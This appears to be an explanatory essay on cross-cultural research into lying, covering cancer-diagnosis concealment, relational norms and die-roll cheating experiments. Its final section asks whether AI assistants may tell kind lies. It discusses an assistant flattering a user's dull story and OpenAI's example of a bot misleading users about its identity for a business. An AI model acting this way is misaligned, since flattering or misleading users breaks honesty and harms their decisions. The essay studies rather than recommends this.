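In the survey, Korean Americans tended to reject life-sustaining technology for themselves but favour it in general. The researchers later interviewed a typical respondent, a 79-year-old, to find out why. According to *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics*, elderly Korean Americans expected families to hide the diagnosis from a gravely ill relative and to do everything to keep that relative alive. A person can accept these duties towards a parent without wanting the same treatment.

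### Is East Asia moving towards disclosure?

There is little evidence that attitudes have shifted. In *Current status of and barriers to the treatment of advanced-stage liver cancer* (2022), 60% of the Chinese doctors surveyed thought that patients with liver cancer should know their true condition, and support was higher in richer areas and leading hospitals. A single survey cannot show whether that support has grown. A 2025 review, *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, still describes China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as emphasizing family involvement in medical decisions, particularly about telling the patient the truth.

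What doctors tell patients still depends largely on the family. *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes hospitals in two large northern Chinese cities, where some doctors have recently begun advising families to tell the patient everything. If the family refuses, the doctors normally give way. One doctor said he asks the patient to sit out of earshot while he talks to the relatives.

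He, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge of a cancer diagnosis is a protective factor*, used a Shanghai registry of 12,327 people with breast cancer that recorded whether patients knew their diagnosis. About 75% knew in the earliest period, which began in 2002, and about 78% knew in both 2007–2011 and 2012–2016. The difference between age groups was much larger, with 56% of patients aged 75 or over knowing, compared with 79% of younger patients. The figures end in 2016, and they may overstate openness about diagnoses in general, because it is hard to operate on a patient's breast without telling her why.

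Older people's own wishes are mixed. In *TO TELL OR NOT TO TELL*, Lou and Liu (2022) surveyed 571 older adults in Shanghai in late 2021 about disclosure to themselves and to people close to them. About a third (34%) consistently favoured openness, both for themselves and for others, while half held conflicting values. None of these studies compares similar people's answers to the same question at two dates, so the evidence that attitudes have changed is mostly reports that some doctors now advise openness. The registry suggests that any change in practice before 2017 was slow.

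A patient may not know the truth even when the family has hidden nothing, because a doctor can tell the truth and still leave the patient with false hope. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* (2023) cites a Japanese survey in which only 39% of patients with advanced cancer recognised that it was incurable. But the review also cites American research in which 69% of patients with advanced lung cancer did not report understanding that chemotherapy was very unlikely to cure them.

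Families who try to conceal a diagnosis often fail. *Conspiracy of Silence in Head and Neck Cancer Diagnosis* (2024) describes a Chinese study of 97 patients who knew they had cancer. Doctors had told 20 of them and relatives had told 17, but 60 had found out for themselves, for example from medical records or a change in how their relatives behaved. According to *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* (2023), some patients then pretend not to know, out of concern for the relatives who are trying to protect them.

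Hiding a cancer diagnosis is meant to benefit the patient, but the evidence that it does is weak. A study by He and colleagues matched patients who knew their diagnosis with similar patients who did not, and found that 79% of those who knew and 74% of those who did not were alive after five years. Knowing may have helped patients take part in their treatment. Alternatively, families may have been more likely to hide the diagnosis from visibly frail patients. The matching could account for frailty only if it showed up in the records, and the cancer's stage was missing for 27% of patients.

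*Chinese medical teachers' cultural attitudes influence palliative care education* (2021) cites research in which Chinese patients favored telling patients the truth more often than their families or doctors did. A survey of relatives would therefore probably make concealment look more acceptable than a survey of patients would.

### When a parent is in the wrong

Research on wrongs in general, most of them not lies, can help explain when closeness excuses an act and when it makes the act worse. Brian Earp and colleagues proposed the relational norms model in 2021. According to the model, people expect different things of different relationships, such as care, fair return, respect for rank or sexual fidelity, and they judge an act more harshly when it breaks the expectations of the relationship in question. In two large studies, these expectations predicted judgments of wrongness better than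 how closely related or how intimate the two people were.

On this account, the effect of closeness on how people judge an act depends on what they expect of the relationship. Refusing to look after someone with flu is worse from a brother than from a salesman, because people expect brothers to care for each other. Keeping an unequal share of the profits is worse from a business partner than from a mother, because people expect business partners to keep track of what each is owed. A daughter's concealing a diagnosis could count as care, while a seller who conceals a fault in a used car breaks the terms of a fair sale.

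*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) reports three experiments by researchers at Wuhan University, who drew on work by Earp and colleagues. In the first, 454 Chinese adults read about eight wrongs, and each participant imagined that either a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson had committed them. In one, the participant does 80% of a job but the other person gives them only half the pay. Participants judged these acts least immoral when a parent committed them and most immoral when a salesperson did.

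In the third experiment, 273 Americans and 301 Chinese people judged 24 wrongs. Participants again rated wrongs by parents as the least immoral. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, but the Americans judged parents more harshly. This interaction between relationship and culture had a partial eta squared of 0.08, meaning it accounted for about 8% of the variation that the separate effects of relationship and culture left unexplained. A general tendency in one group to give harsher ratings cannot explain this pattern, but age might, since the Americans averaged 44 years old and the Chinese participants 28.

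One of the published confidence intervals must be wrong. In the second experiment, which used a scale from 1 to 7, the article gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.34 to −0.13 for the difference between wrongs by parents and wrongs by superiors, which fits the averages of 5.37 and 5.61. It gives the same interval for the difference between parents and salespeople in the third experiment, which used a scale from 1 to 100. A difference of a quarter of a point on that scale would be trivial, and two experiments would hardly produce identical intervals by chance, so someone probably copied the interval from the second experiment by mistake. The article therefore leaves unclear how large the difference between parents and salespeople was. The interaction does not depend on this interval. The published test, F(3, 1716) = 51.88, gives a partial eta squared of (3 × 51.88) / (3 × 51.88 + 1716), or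 0.083, as it should.

It is also uncertain whether any of the 24 wrongs is a lie. The researchers adapted them from an earlier study and printed one example for each of five moral domains:

- causing someone emotional harm without apologising
- eating more than an equal share of food
- failing to stand up for someone
- interrupting an important meeting
- using sexually lewd language

None of these is a lie, and people may find it easier to forgive a parent for taking more than a fair share of dinner than for lying to a child about who their parents are. The experiment is evidence that people are lenient towards parents in general, but only indirect evidence that they are lenient towards parents' lies.

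The researchers wanted to know how victims judge wrongs, because most earlier studies had asked onlookers. The participant is clearly the victim in the example about pay, but the sample wording for the 24 wrongs has "your parents" or another wrongdoer doing something to "Person B". Some participants may have imagined their mother wronging a neighbour, which would make them relatives of the wrongdoer instead of victims.

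### Refusing to report a brother

*The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five experiments, with 2,170 participants in all, on how people respond when someone close to them or someone distant wrongs somebody else. Participants wanted the authorities to punish a close person less than a distant one, but they punished the close person more themselves and were more willing to confront that person directly. These differences grew with closeness and held for wrongs of varying severity. When the wrongdoer was someone close, participants blamed themselves as well as that person, and tended to see themselves as both victim and perpetrator.

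The punishments in *The Relational Nature of Punishment* were not ratings of how acceptable the act was, and the two can differ. A woman whose brother has cheated his landlord with a false story may refuse to tell the landlord and then not speak to her brother for a month. Someone who asked her only whether the landlord should call the police would wrongly think she took the lie lightly. So a person who protects a relative may still condemn what the relative did, and the passenger who would lie in court for his friend may intend to have a hard conversation with him afterwards.

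### Why lies to outsiders can still seem more acceptable

DePaulo and Kashy pointed out that closeness can count both for and against a lie, so these results are compatible with the students' view that lying to outsiders is more acceptable than lying to one's own people. In an invented example, every lie starts with a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 (never acceptable) to 7 (always acceptable), and the target's closeness is 3 for a mother and 1 for a stranger. A lie loses 0.5 for each point of closeness because it betrays trust. A lie that protects its target also gains 0.8 for each point of closeness, because people expect care from those close to them.

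| Lie | Told to a mother | Told to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish lie | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A lie to protect the target | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Average | 3.7 | 3.9 |

On average, people find it slightly more acceptable to lie to strangers. This holds for selfish lies here, but the order reverses for protective ones. Mealy and colleagues' six kinds of lie included boasting, lying for gain and lies that raise another person's self-esteem, so an average across them could hide such a reversal.

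Many of the lies parents tell fit neither row well. A parent who falsely says she left her money at home avoids an argument, and may also keep the child from getting a toy that would break within a day. Among Chinese parents, 38% say they have passed off a father's night out as a business meeting, as do 10% of American parents, and it is hard to see what the child gains from this lie. Parents may allow themselves such lies because they have authority over the child, or because they think a small child has less right to the truth than an adult. Under the relational norms model, both reasons would count as expectations about rank, and they would not excuse telling the same lie to an adult sister.

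Studies also differ in who judges the lies. Heyman and colleagues asked the liars about lies they might tell again, and most studies of concealed diagnoses survey doctors, relatives or people who are not yet ill. The students in Ecuador and the United States rated lies to insiders and outsiders but, as far as the abstract shows, were not the target of any of them. Lenient judgments of family lies therefore often come from the people who tell them.

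Researchers could test whether being close to a patient or being expected to look after them does more to excuse a protective lie. They could ask people to judge a nurse who met the patient that morning and a cousin who has not visited for years, both of whom hide the diagnosis. If closeness matters more, people should find the cousin's lie more acceptable. If the expectation of care matters more, they should be more accepting of the nurse's, unless they also expect nurses to be more honest than relatives.

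## What people do when lying pays

People often tell lies that they think are wrong. Most of the American and Chinese parents Heyman and colleagues questioned had told their children lies that parents, on average, rated as rather bad. But those parents were reporting their own behaviour, and people may forget their lies or not admit them. To check whether people's behaviour matches their judgments, researchers need a situation in which people can lie for money and researchers can detect the lying.

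### Estimating lies that nobody sees

Researchers usually use a private die roll to test whether people will lie for money. In *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, participants rolled a die inside a covered cup and reported the number. Reports of 1 to 5 earned them 2 to 10 yuan, and a reported 6 earned nothing. The rest of the 10 yuan went to an institution the participant had picked. Nobody else could see the die, so nobody could prove a report false.

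The researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they know how often each number should come up. Suppose that 600 people each guess in their heads what a die will show, and win a prize if they say they guessed right. About 100 of them will really have guessed right. If 180 people, or 30%, claim the prize, about 80 have lied. That is 13% of all the participants. But only the 500 who guessed wrong had a reason to lie, and 80 is 16% of them. If p is the chance of a right guess and r is the share of people who claim one, the share of losers who lie is:

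(r − p) / (1 − p) = (0.30 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.16

If the people who guessed right are as honest as everyone else, about 16% of all 600 would have lied after a wrong guess. This estimate assumes that nobody who guessed right denies it. If some do, perhaps to avoid looking greedy, the estimate is too low.

The estimate also depends on luck, because more or fewer than 100 of 600 participants may guess right. With 600 participants, the 95% interval around 16% runs from about 12% to 20%. With 60, it would run from about 2% to 30%, which is too wide to show whether two countries differ.

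### Lying at the expense of one's own side, and for its benefit

In *Essays in Moral Decisions*, a doctoral dissertation at the Norwegian School of Economics, Martuza (2024) tested whether Americans cheat political opponents more readily than people who vote as they do. Each of the 1,177 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, learned whether another participant voted for the same party or the other one, then silently guessed whether a virtual die would come up odd or even. Participants who said they had guessed right got 75 cents. If they said they had guessed wrong, the other participant got the money.

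| | Other person votes for the same party | Other person votes for the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 622 | 555 |
| Right guesses expected by chance | 311 | 278 |
| Right guesses claimed | 458 | 400 |
| Estimated share of losers who lied | 47% | 44% |

Participants were no readier to take money from an opponent than from a fellow voter. Martuza concluded that the data rule out a tendency to cheat opponents more by at least 5 percentage points, but that test treats the estimated number of liars as an exact count. Allowing for luck in the guesses, the 90% interval runs from about 12 points more cheating of fellow voters to about 5 points more cheating of opponents, so it does not quite rule out a 5-point difference. The dissertation describes its conclusions as preliminary, but *Intergroup Bias in Selfish and Other Benefitting Dishonesty* (Martuza, Sjåstad and colleagues, 2025)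 has since reported a third experiment, with 2,341 people, that replicated the result.

Participants overestimated the share of liars among their opponents by about 10 percentage points, but among their own side by only about 1 point.

The method can detect when people care who loses. In other experiments in the dissertation, people were more willing to cheat a big business than a small one, and participants from nine countries cheated women 22% less than people whose sex they did not know. A similarly large difference in how much people cheated fellow voters and opponents would probably have shown up.

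In a second experiment, with 1,710 people, the liar gained nothing. When a right guess earned a bonus for someone from the participant's own party, 61.9% said they had guessed right, compared with 52.8% when the bonus went to a political opponent. Martuza and colleagues describe this as a gap of 9 percentage points, but that is the gap among all participants, including the half who had guessed right and could help without lying. The estimated gap in willingness to lie is therefore twice as large, at about 18 points (24% against 6%).

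Martuza concludes that participants lied out of affection for their own side rather than hostility to the other. In a third version, claiming a right guess paid a fellow voter and claiming a wrong one paid an opponent, and 60.0% claimed to be right. So participants did not lie more when doing so also cost an opponent money. They also did not, on average, deny right guesses to stop an opponent from getting a bonus. But an average can hide lies in opposite directions. If 15% of those who guessed wrong lied to help an opponent, and 9% of those who guessed right lied to deprive one, 53% would claim a right guess, almost exactly the observed figure.

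Cadsby, Du and Song (2016) conclude in *In-group favoritism and moral decision-making* that some Chinese students also lied to get a fellow group member more money when they gained nothing themselves. The students divided money between someone at their own university and someone at another. According to University of Guelph's *People Will Cheat for Those in Their Social Circle* (2016), more than 70% of those who could choose freely gave more to the student from their own university. Other students were supposed to let a die decide, and 60% tended to choose a division that favoured their fellow student whatever they had rolled. The 60% figure is hard to compare with Martuza's estimates, because an honest roll can also favour a fellow student.

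The two universities were very similar, and Cadsby suggested that such cheating might be far more common between hostile groups. American political parties are a better test of that idea. Martuza's participants did not lie more when an opponent would lose out, so hostility may increase cheating less than Cadsby expected.

Two smaller field experiments that Martuza reviews suggest that whether people lie for their own group depends on circumstances. Southern Italians at a music festival lied more to benefit fellow Southerners than to benefit Northerners, while Northerners showed no such preference. During the harvest, when they had money, coffee farmers in Guatemala cheated more for someone from their own village than for a stranger from another village, but they did not reliably do so before the harvest. The experiments had 248 and 109 participants, so neither is strong evidence that regions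 or seasons differ.

### Suspecting a friend and suspecting a stranger

In Martuza's and Cadsby's experiments, the people who lost money never learned that someone had lied. *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* looks at the same kind of lie from the point of view of the person who loses money. In its first experiment, 79 management students imagined that a partner, either a close friend or a stranger, had rolled a die three times in private and reported the first roll. The partner would receive that number of dollars and the student would receive the rest of $6, so a report of 6 would leave the student with nothing.

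The students trusted friends more than strangers. When the partner reported a 6, 35% of those who imagined a stranger thought the report was false, compared with 8% of those who imagined a friend. When the partner reported a 1, 2 or 3, the students trusted friends and strangers equally. They were also more curious about a stranger's second roll. That roll might have explained a lie, since people find it easier to report a high number they really rolled, even if they rolled it on the wrong turn.

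In the second experiment, 67 students who knew that their partner had lied rated a friend's lie and a stranger's lie as about equally dishonest. They were somewhat more willing to imagine an excuse for the stranger, but the statistical evidence for that difference is borderline. Here, closeness seems to have affected whom the students suspected much more than how dishonest they thought a lie was once they knew about it.

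The students also said they would be unlikely to lie in the same way, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet nearly half of Martuza's losing guessers lied for 75 cents. This difference suggests caution about asking people what they would do, since the students' scenario involved no real partner or money. It does not prove that the students misjudged themselves, because the two groups were in different countries and played somewhat different games.

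### Similar cheating in five countries

*Cut From the Same Cloth* (Mann, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2016) compared cheating in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States, which differ widely in how corrupt people perceive their public sectors to be. The researchers tested 2,495 people, about half of them university students and the rest coffee shop customers, and analysed the 2,179 who finished and who were born in the country and still lived there.

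On each of 20 rolls, participants silently chose the top or the bottom of a virtual die. After seeing the number of dots on both sides, they reported which side they had chosen, and earned more if the reported side had more dots. An honest person would report the better-paying side half the time. On average, participants reported it 58% of the time, so they lied on about (0.58 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 16% of the rolls where they had chosen the worse side. That average could come from a few people who lied on every roll or from many who lied occasionally.

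Country explained only 0.3% of the variation in these reports that remained after accounting for other factors. If the reports varied as much as Mann and colleagues assumed when planning the study, the countries' averages would typically differ from the overall average by only about one percentage point. The difference between students and coffee-shop customers was larger, with students cheating more in every country except Portugal. The students played in a quiet laboratory and the customers in a busy café, so the setting may explain some of this difference.

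Mann and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that people around the world are "similarly dishonest at their core". Among the students alone, country made a significant difference of about four points by the same calculation, mostly because some countries had more students who cheated on nearly every roll. The researchers also found no relationship between cheating and national corruption, but with only five countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Economists who gave a die-roll task to students in 23 countries found more cheating where corruption, tax evasion and political fraud were more common.

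In an earlier study that Mann and colleagues discuss, students in 16 countries flipped a coin in private and won a chocolate if they reported the winning side. The study found no significant differences between countries, but it had only 90 students in each, so each country's estimated rate of lying could easily have been wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction. Differences between countries in this kind of cheating are therefore probably modest, but the evidence doesn't rule them out.

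People expect larger differences than this. Mann and colleagues described the task to 573 other people in the five countries, who predicted that participants would name the better-paying side 70% of the time. They expected more cheating in more corrupt countries, and in every country they expected more cheating from their compatriots than foreigners did.

### What people say they would do

The same research project also surveyed half of its participants about everyday dishonesty. In *The Adaptive Liar*, Garcia-Rada, Mann and colleagues (2018) asked 1,079 people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to do things such as put false qualifications on a CV. The students rated 56 acts in eight areas of life, and the coffee-shop customers rated 49 in seven. Countries that had similar results on the die task differed significantly on 49 of the 56 acts.

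The countries differed more in some areas of life than in others. Country accounted for 1.6% of the otherwise unexplained variation in answers about friends, 5.1% in answers about strangers and 15.6% in answers about religion. People in the five countries therefore gave more similar answers about deceiving friends than about deceiving strangers, which may be because cultures agree more on what friends owe each other than on what strangers do. But the questions about friends and strangers covered different acts, and the answers about strangers were the least consistent with each other.

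Mann and colleagues explain the contrast between the survey and the die task by distinguishing general honesty from norms for particular situations. People may learn from their culture that bribing a traffic policeman is normal, but no culture teaches them what to say about a virtual die. They cite a study of United Nations diplomats in New York, in which those from more corrupt countries left more parking fines unpaid. Unpaid fines are recorded, so this result cannot come from how people answer surveys, although leaving a fine unpaid is not lying.

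Another possibility is that people admit to dishonesty more freely in some countries than in others. Garcia-Rada and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it should not affect their main conclusions if the wish to give a respectable answer influences answers about every area of life similarly. A similar influence across all areas would explain why one country's answers are higher overall, but not why the gaps between countries are so much wider for religion than for friends. However, if people in some countries are especially reluctant to admit dishonesty about religion, that alone could widen the gaps there.

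### Coins for a neighbour or a distant stranger

Students and café customers in big cities are a narrow sample of humanity, so anthropologists have taken a similar game to villages. Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues describe it in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* (2016). A player has 30 coins, a die with two colours and two cups, each for a different recipient. For each coin, the player thinks of a cup and rolls the die. If one colour comes up, the coin should go into the cup she thought of. If the other colour comes up, it should go into the other cup. Only the player knows which cup she thought of.

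An honest player will put about 15 coins in each cup. She has about a 5% chance of putting 20 or more in a given cup by luck, so a lopsided result doesn't prove she cheated. But if 150 players put an average of 16 coins in their neighbours' cups, luck is a very unlikely explanation.

In one version of the game in *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), players divided coins between themselves and an anonymous person of the same religion who lived far away. In another, they divided coins between a local person of their religion and the distant one. Other versions included someone of a different religion. Most of the other studies mix closeness with shared religion, but this design separates them. The distant believer is a stranger who shares the player's religion, so favouring a local believer over him is a matter of closeness rather than religion.

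In 2014, the anthropologist Daniel Hruschka and colleagues published results from a version of the game played in eight societies. People with better government services and more secure food supplies followed the rule more closely, while others were more likely to favour their own community. This fits the idea that people bend rules for those near them when they rely on their help.

The larger project that followed had 2,228 participants in 15 populations, according to *Material insecurity and religiosity* (2024). Martin Lang and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who thought their god watched and punished wrongdoing showed less favouritism towards locals at the expense of distant believers. In the 2023 analysis, whether people thought their god cared about morality made no reliable difference to how they played.

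The coin games are limited as evidence about lying because the player secretly breaks a rule without making a false statement, which is cheating but not a lie as defined here. The games therefore show how far people will cheat for a neighbour, but not whether they would lie for one.

### A lie to the researcher

In every experiment in this table, whoever gains or loses, the only person who hears a false report is the researcher.

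| Experiment | Who hears the report | Who gains from cheating | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann and colleagues | The researcher | The liar | The researcher |
| Martuza, lying for oneself | The researcher | The liar | A voter for the same or the other party |
| Martuza, lying for others | The researcher | A voter for the same or the other party | The researcher or an opponent |
| Cadsby and colleagues | The researcher | A student at the liar's university | A student at another university |
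| Coin game with a neighbour | Nobody, since there is no report | The neighbour | A distant believer |

The researcher is a stranger to nearly all participants. When Martuza's Democrats cheated other Democrats, they took money from them but did not lie to them. According to NHH, neither the people who lost money nor those who gained it knew that someone's dishonesty was the reason. So the finding that party made no difference to selfish cheating does not contradict the Ecuadorian and American students, who thought it more acceptable to lie to outsiders. The students were judging whom it is acceptable to deceive, while the experiments varied who lost money.

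The experimental results do match what people say about lying for others. Many people say they would lie in court for a friend, and participants in the United States and China did lie to a researcher for someone from their own group. But the stakes in the experiments were small, and there was no oath, no injured pedestrian and no risk of discovery.

The method depends on anonymity, which also removes much of what makes lying to family and friends different. A man who lies to his sister may have to keep the story straight for years, and she may stop trusting him if she finds out. He may also lie to spare her feelings, a motive he wouldn't have with a researcher. Cheating in one setting may also not predict cheating in another. In a 1928 American study by Hartshorne and May, described by Garcia-Rada and colleagues, about 1,100 children had chances to cheat at school, at home and at parties.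 Children behaved fairly consistently when the same situation came up again, but those who cheated in one kind of situation were not much more likely to cheat in another.

Researchers could test lies to friends directly by having people act out the scenario that the management students only imagined. One friend would roll a die in private and tell the other the result, and the listener would lose money when the reported number was high. Pairs of strangers would play the same game, and the study would run in several countries. The researchers would have to stop friends from sharing the money afterwards, because someone who plans to buy his friend dinner with the winnings has less reason to feel that he has cheated her.

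## An AI system and the people it does not know

In most of the experiments with real money, participants lied to a researcher they did not know. AI assistants, which are programs that answer typed questions and carry out requests, also deal almost entirely with people they do not know. Two of the best known are ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. One could argue that such programs need not be very honest:

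1. People find lies to outsiders more acceptable than lies to their own people.
2. The people who use an AI assistant are strangers to it.
3. So people should be more lenient about its lies to them than about a friend's.

Suppose a man shows an AI assistant a dull short story that he has worked on for a year. If the argument is right, the assistant would deserve less blame than his sister for calling it gripping.

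A lie, as defined here, requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system believes anything. A rough substitute for knowing its beliefs is to compare its answers in different circumstances. If the assistant calls the story dull when someone submits it anonymously for grading, but tells the author that it is gripping, its praise can count as a lie. Many false statements by assistants are only mistakes, although the Shuar-Achuar participants who said the doctor lied about the girl's cancer might call a confident mistake a lie too.

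### Outsiders and strangers

The results from students in Ecuador and the United States give the first step some support, but people may find one lie more acceptable than another and still condemn both. For example, they might rate the acceptability of a selfish lie 2 out of 7 when it deceives an insider and 3 when it deceives an outsider.

The students also judged lies to another group, not to strangers. It is hard to say which group an AI assistant belongs to, since it has no family, congregation or home town. People seem to allow themselves more lies to outsiders because they owe more to those close to them. If an assistant has nobody close to it, everyone it deals with is a stranger, and it has no stricter standard to relax for them.

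An AI system's closest equivalent to an in-group may be the company that runs it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships between people and AI systems "layered" because a third party, the provider, shapes their interactions. If the man enjoys the praise for his story and keeps paying for the assistant, the provider gains. The lie then resembles a shop assistant's compliment on a coat that doesn't fit, which may please the customer but also sells the coat. In the seven-country sample, ratings of a lie differed by more than a point on a 7-point scale depending on who gained from it. Any leniency people show because the target is a stranger could easily disappear once they notice that the provider profits.

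### The user hears the lie

Most of the ratings come from people who imagined telling a lie or read about someone else telling one, whereas an assistant's users are the people it would be lying to. People in these two positions can judge lies differently. Someone who would falsely tell a stranger that her hat suits her may still want an honest opinion of their own hat. Similarly, Chinese patients favoured telling patients the truth more often than their families did.

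Users may not think of the assistant as a stranger either. Earp and colleagues point out that people use these systems as assistants, tutors, life coaches, friends and romantic partners, and that repeated, personal conversations can feel like a continuing relationship. They argue that people's expectations depend on the role. In their example, a user says he is lonely and depressed, and a chatbot replies that it has to change the subject. This might seem a reasonable limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser, but it would look like a fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems.

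Earp and colleagues build on the relational norms model. Applied to lying, the model suggests that users might forgive a companion app for exaggerating how good a poem is, since they expect care from it, but not a financial adviser for exaggerating how safe a pension is. The same assistant may do both jobs in one evening. A user can ask it to check her tax return and then tell it about her divorce, and nothing on the screen shows that its role has changed from accountant to friend.

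The management students in the die-roll scenario were less likely to suspect a friend of lying than a stranger, but they judged a friend's lie no more leniently once they knew of it. If users who regard an AI assistant as a friend respond in the same way, those who feel closest to it would be the easiest to deceive and no more forgiving when they found out.

Some of the usual excuses for a friend's white lie also do not apply to an AI system. Earp and colleagues note that AI systems do not tire and probably have no conscious experience. A tired friend may say that the fourth draft of a letter is perfect because she wants to go to bed, but an assistant does not have that excuse. A guest who says he loved a dull dinner at least shows that he likes his host. OpenAI gives an example in which a user says he feels lonely, and says the assistant should not reply that talking to him makes it "so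 happy", because this escalates emotional closeness. If the system feels nothing, the reply is also false, and it lacks the affection that would excuse it in a friend.

Users in some countries may be more willing than users in others to treat a chatbot as a friend. That alone would not show whether they would accept its lies, because closeness can make a lie seem either more or less acceptable. Researchers would have to ask users in each country how they would feel if a tutor, a companion or a customer service program told *them* something kind but untrue.

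### What the developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on honesty, and neither makes an exception for strangers. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic mostly relies on judgment instead of fixed rules. Honesty is not among the hard constraints, the short list of things Claude must never do, but Anthropic wants it to work in much the same way. Anthropic gives the example of people who say they love a gift they dislike, and writes that "Claude should not even tell white lies of this kind" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

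OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" by default. (A developer here is a business or programmer who builds a product on OpenAI's models.) Only explicit instructions can override this default. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes about teenagers, false premises and the assistant's limits, along with some unspecified small ones, but no change to the rule on lying.

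Both companies count more things as dishonest than this reference counts as lies. The table lists some of the differences. The entries for Anthropic on vague answers and confidential instructions are based on *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, a forum post that restates the rules.

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A kind falsehood | Claude should not tell it | The default against "intentionally untrue statements" is broad enough to cover it |
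| A vague answer meant to placate someone | It breaks the honesty norms | It is "lying by omission" if it deliberately hides something that would materially change the user's understanding |
| A question about confidential instructions | Claude can keep their contents secret but should say that they exist | The assistant should decline to confirm or deny them, and lie only as a last resort |

OpenAI's exceptions do not closely match how people judge lies. In one of its examples, a business has built a chatbot called Fred on OpenAI's model GPT-4 and does not want customers to know. When a user asks, OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred". This misleads the user for the benefit of the business, and the user cannot see the instruction behind it. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead others may break its usage policies. Still, the assistant can mislead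 a user at a business's request, but not on its own initiative to spare the user's feelings. Students in several countries, by contrast, were more lenient about kind lies than about selfish ones.

### Why people who approve of some lies may want a fixed rule

A rule against all white lies may make sense even if most people think that some white lies are fine. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues propose that people consider a harmful lie much worse than a hurtful truth, so they prefer a speaker who simply tells the truth when nobody knows which one a situation will produce.

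In the first experiment, 199 people read about an employee who is about to give an important presentation in an ill-fitting suit and asks a colleague how he looks. Some participants judged two versions. In one, the employee has no other suit, so the truth can only hurt him, and 55% thought lying was the more ethical choice. In the other, he can change, so the truth would help him, and 78% thought the colleague should tell the truth. The rest did not know whether he had another suit, and chose between telling the truth, lying and finding out first. The table compares their choices with the policies that the first group's two answers implied.

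| Policy | Implied when participants knew about the suit | Chosen when they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth whatever the consequences | 40% | 58% |
| Let the answer depend on the consequences | 44% | 29% |
| Lie whatever the consequences | 16% | 13% |

Asking seems sensible if the right answer depends on whether there is another suit and nothing is lost by asking. Yet only half as many people chose to ask as chose to tell the truth. Jensen and colleagues found the same pattern when each participant answered every version, so it does not seem to come from people failing to think the choices through.

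A second experiment put participants in a position closer to that of an assistant's user. Each of 240 people learned how an adviser had behaved in an earlier game. The adviser had flipped a coin and had to report the result, which would either earn or cost another player a dollar. One adviser reported the result truthfully without knowing whether the other player would gain or lose, while the other adviser asked to see the payoffs first. The participants then guessed how much money was in a jar, received the adviser's estimate and could revise their guess. They earned a bonus if they came within a dollar.

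On average, participants moved 68% of the way towards the estimate of the adviser who had simply told the truth, and 52% of the way towards the estimate of the one who had checked the payoffs. Someone who guessed $10 and then heard an estimate of $20 would have ended at $16.80 with the first adviser and $15.20 with the second. The evidence from this experiment is modest, since participants did not rate the two advisers significantly differently when asked separately how trustworthy they seemed. But when Jensen and colleagues combined 13 of their studies, they found a clear preference for unconditional honesty, of about half a standard deviation, wherever checking first could lead to a harmful lie.

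The preference also extended to friends. In another experiment, 448 participants read how someone would give feedback to a colleague. They preferred to have the unconditionally honest person as a friend, colleague, manager or leader, rather than the person who first found out how the truth would affect the colleague. So whether users see an assistant as a friend may matter less than it seems.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the advantage disappeared when advisers promised in advance to report whichever side of the coin would earn the other player $5, even if that meant lying. Participants rated these advisers and the unconditionally honest ones equally moral, at 5.34 out of 7. Without such a promise, the advisers who checked first scored 4.69 and the honest ones 5.41. More people failed the comprehension questions in the version with the promise, so the remaining participants may have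 been more attentive. Still, the result suggests people value the fixed rule mainly as protection against harmful lies. If a developer could guarantee that its assistant would tell only helpful lies, people might think no less of the assistant for telling them.

Participants may have held this preference partly because they were too suspicious. They estimated a chance of about 25% that someone who checked first would tell a harmful lie, but when Jensen and colleagues had people play the game, only one of the 78 who could have told a harmful lie did so. However, the players had nothing to gain from such a lie, unlike a company that profits when its users are pleased.

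The participants in these experiments did not judge an AI system, and the researchers did not compare countries. The researchers suggest the preference may be weaker in cultures that give more weight to relationships, where finding out how the truth will affect someone could seem considerate instead of suspicious.

### One way of answering, a million people

A friend who decides whether to lie about a suit decides once, for someone she knows, but a developer who decides whether its assistant can tell kind lies decides for everyone who asks. Suppose a million people ask an assistant about an unsuitable suit, and 600,000 of them have nothing else to wear. The assistant guesses who they are and tells them the suit looks fine, and it tells everyone else the truth. The table shows the results at three levels of accuracy, with the assistant equally accurate about both kinds of user.

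| How often the assistant guesses right | Users spared a useless hurtful truth | Users harmed by a lie | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300,000 | 200,000 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 450,000 | 100,000 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 540,000 | 40,000 | 13.5 |

An assistant that always told the truth would harm nobody with a lie, but it would not spare anyone a useless hurtful truth. At 75% accuracy, telling kind lies does more good than harm unless a harmful lie is at least 4.5 times as bad as a useless hurtful truth.

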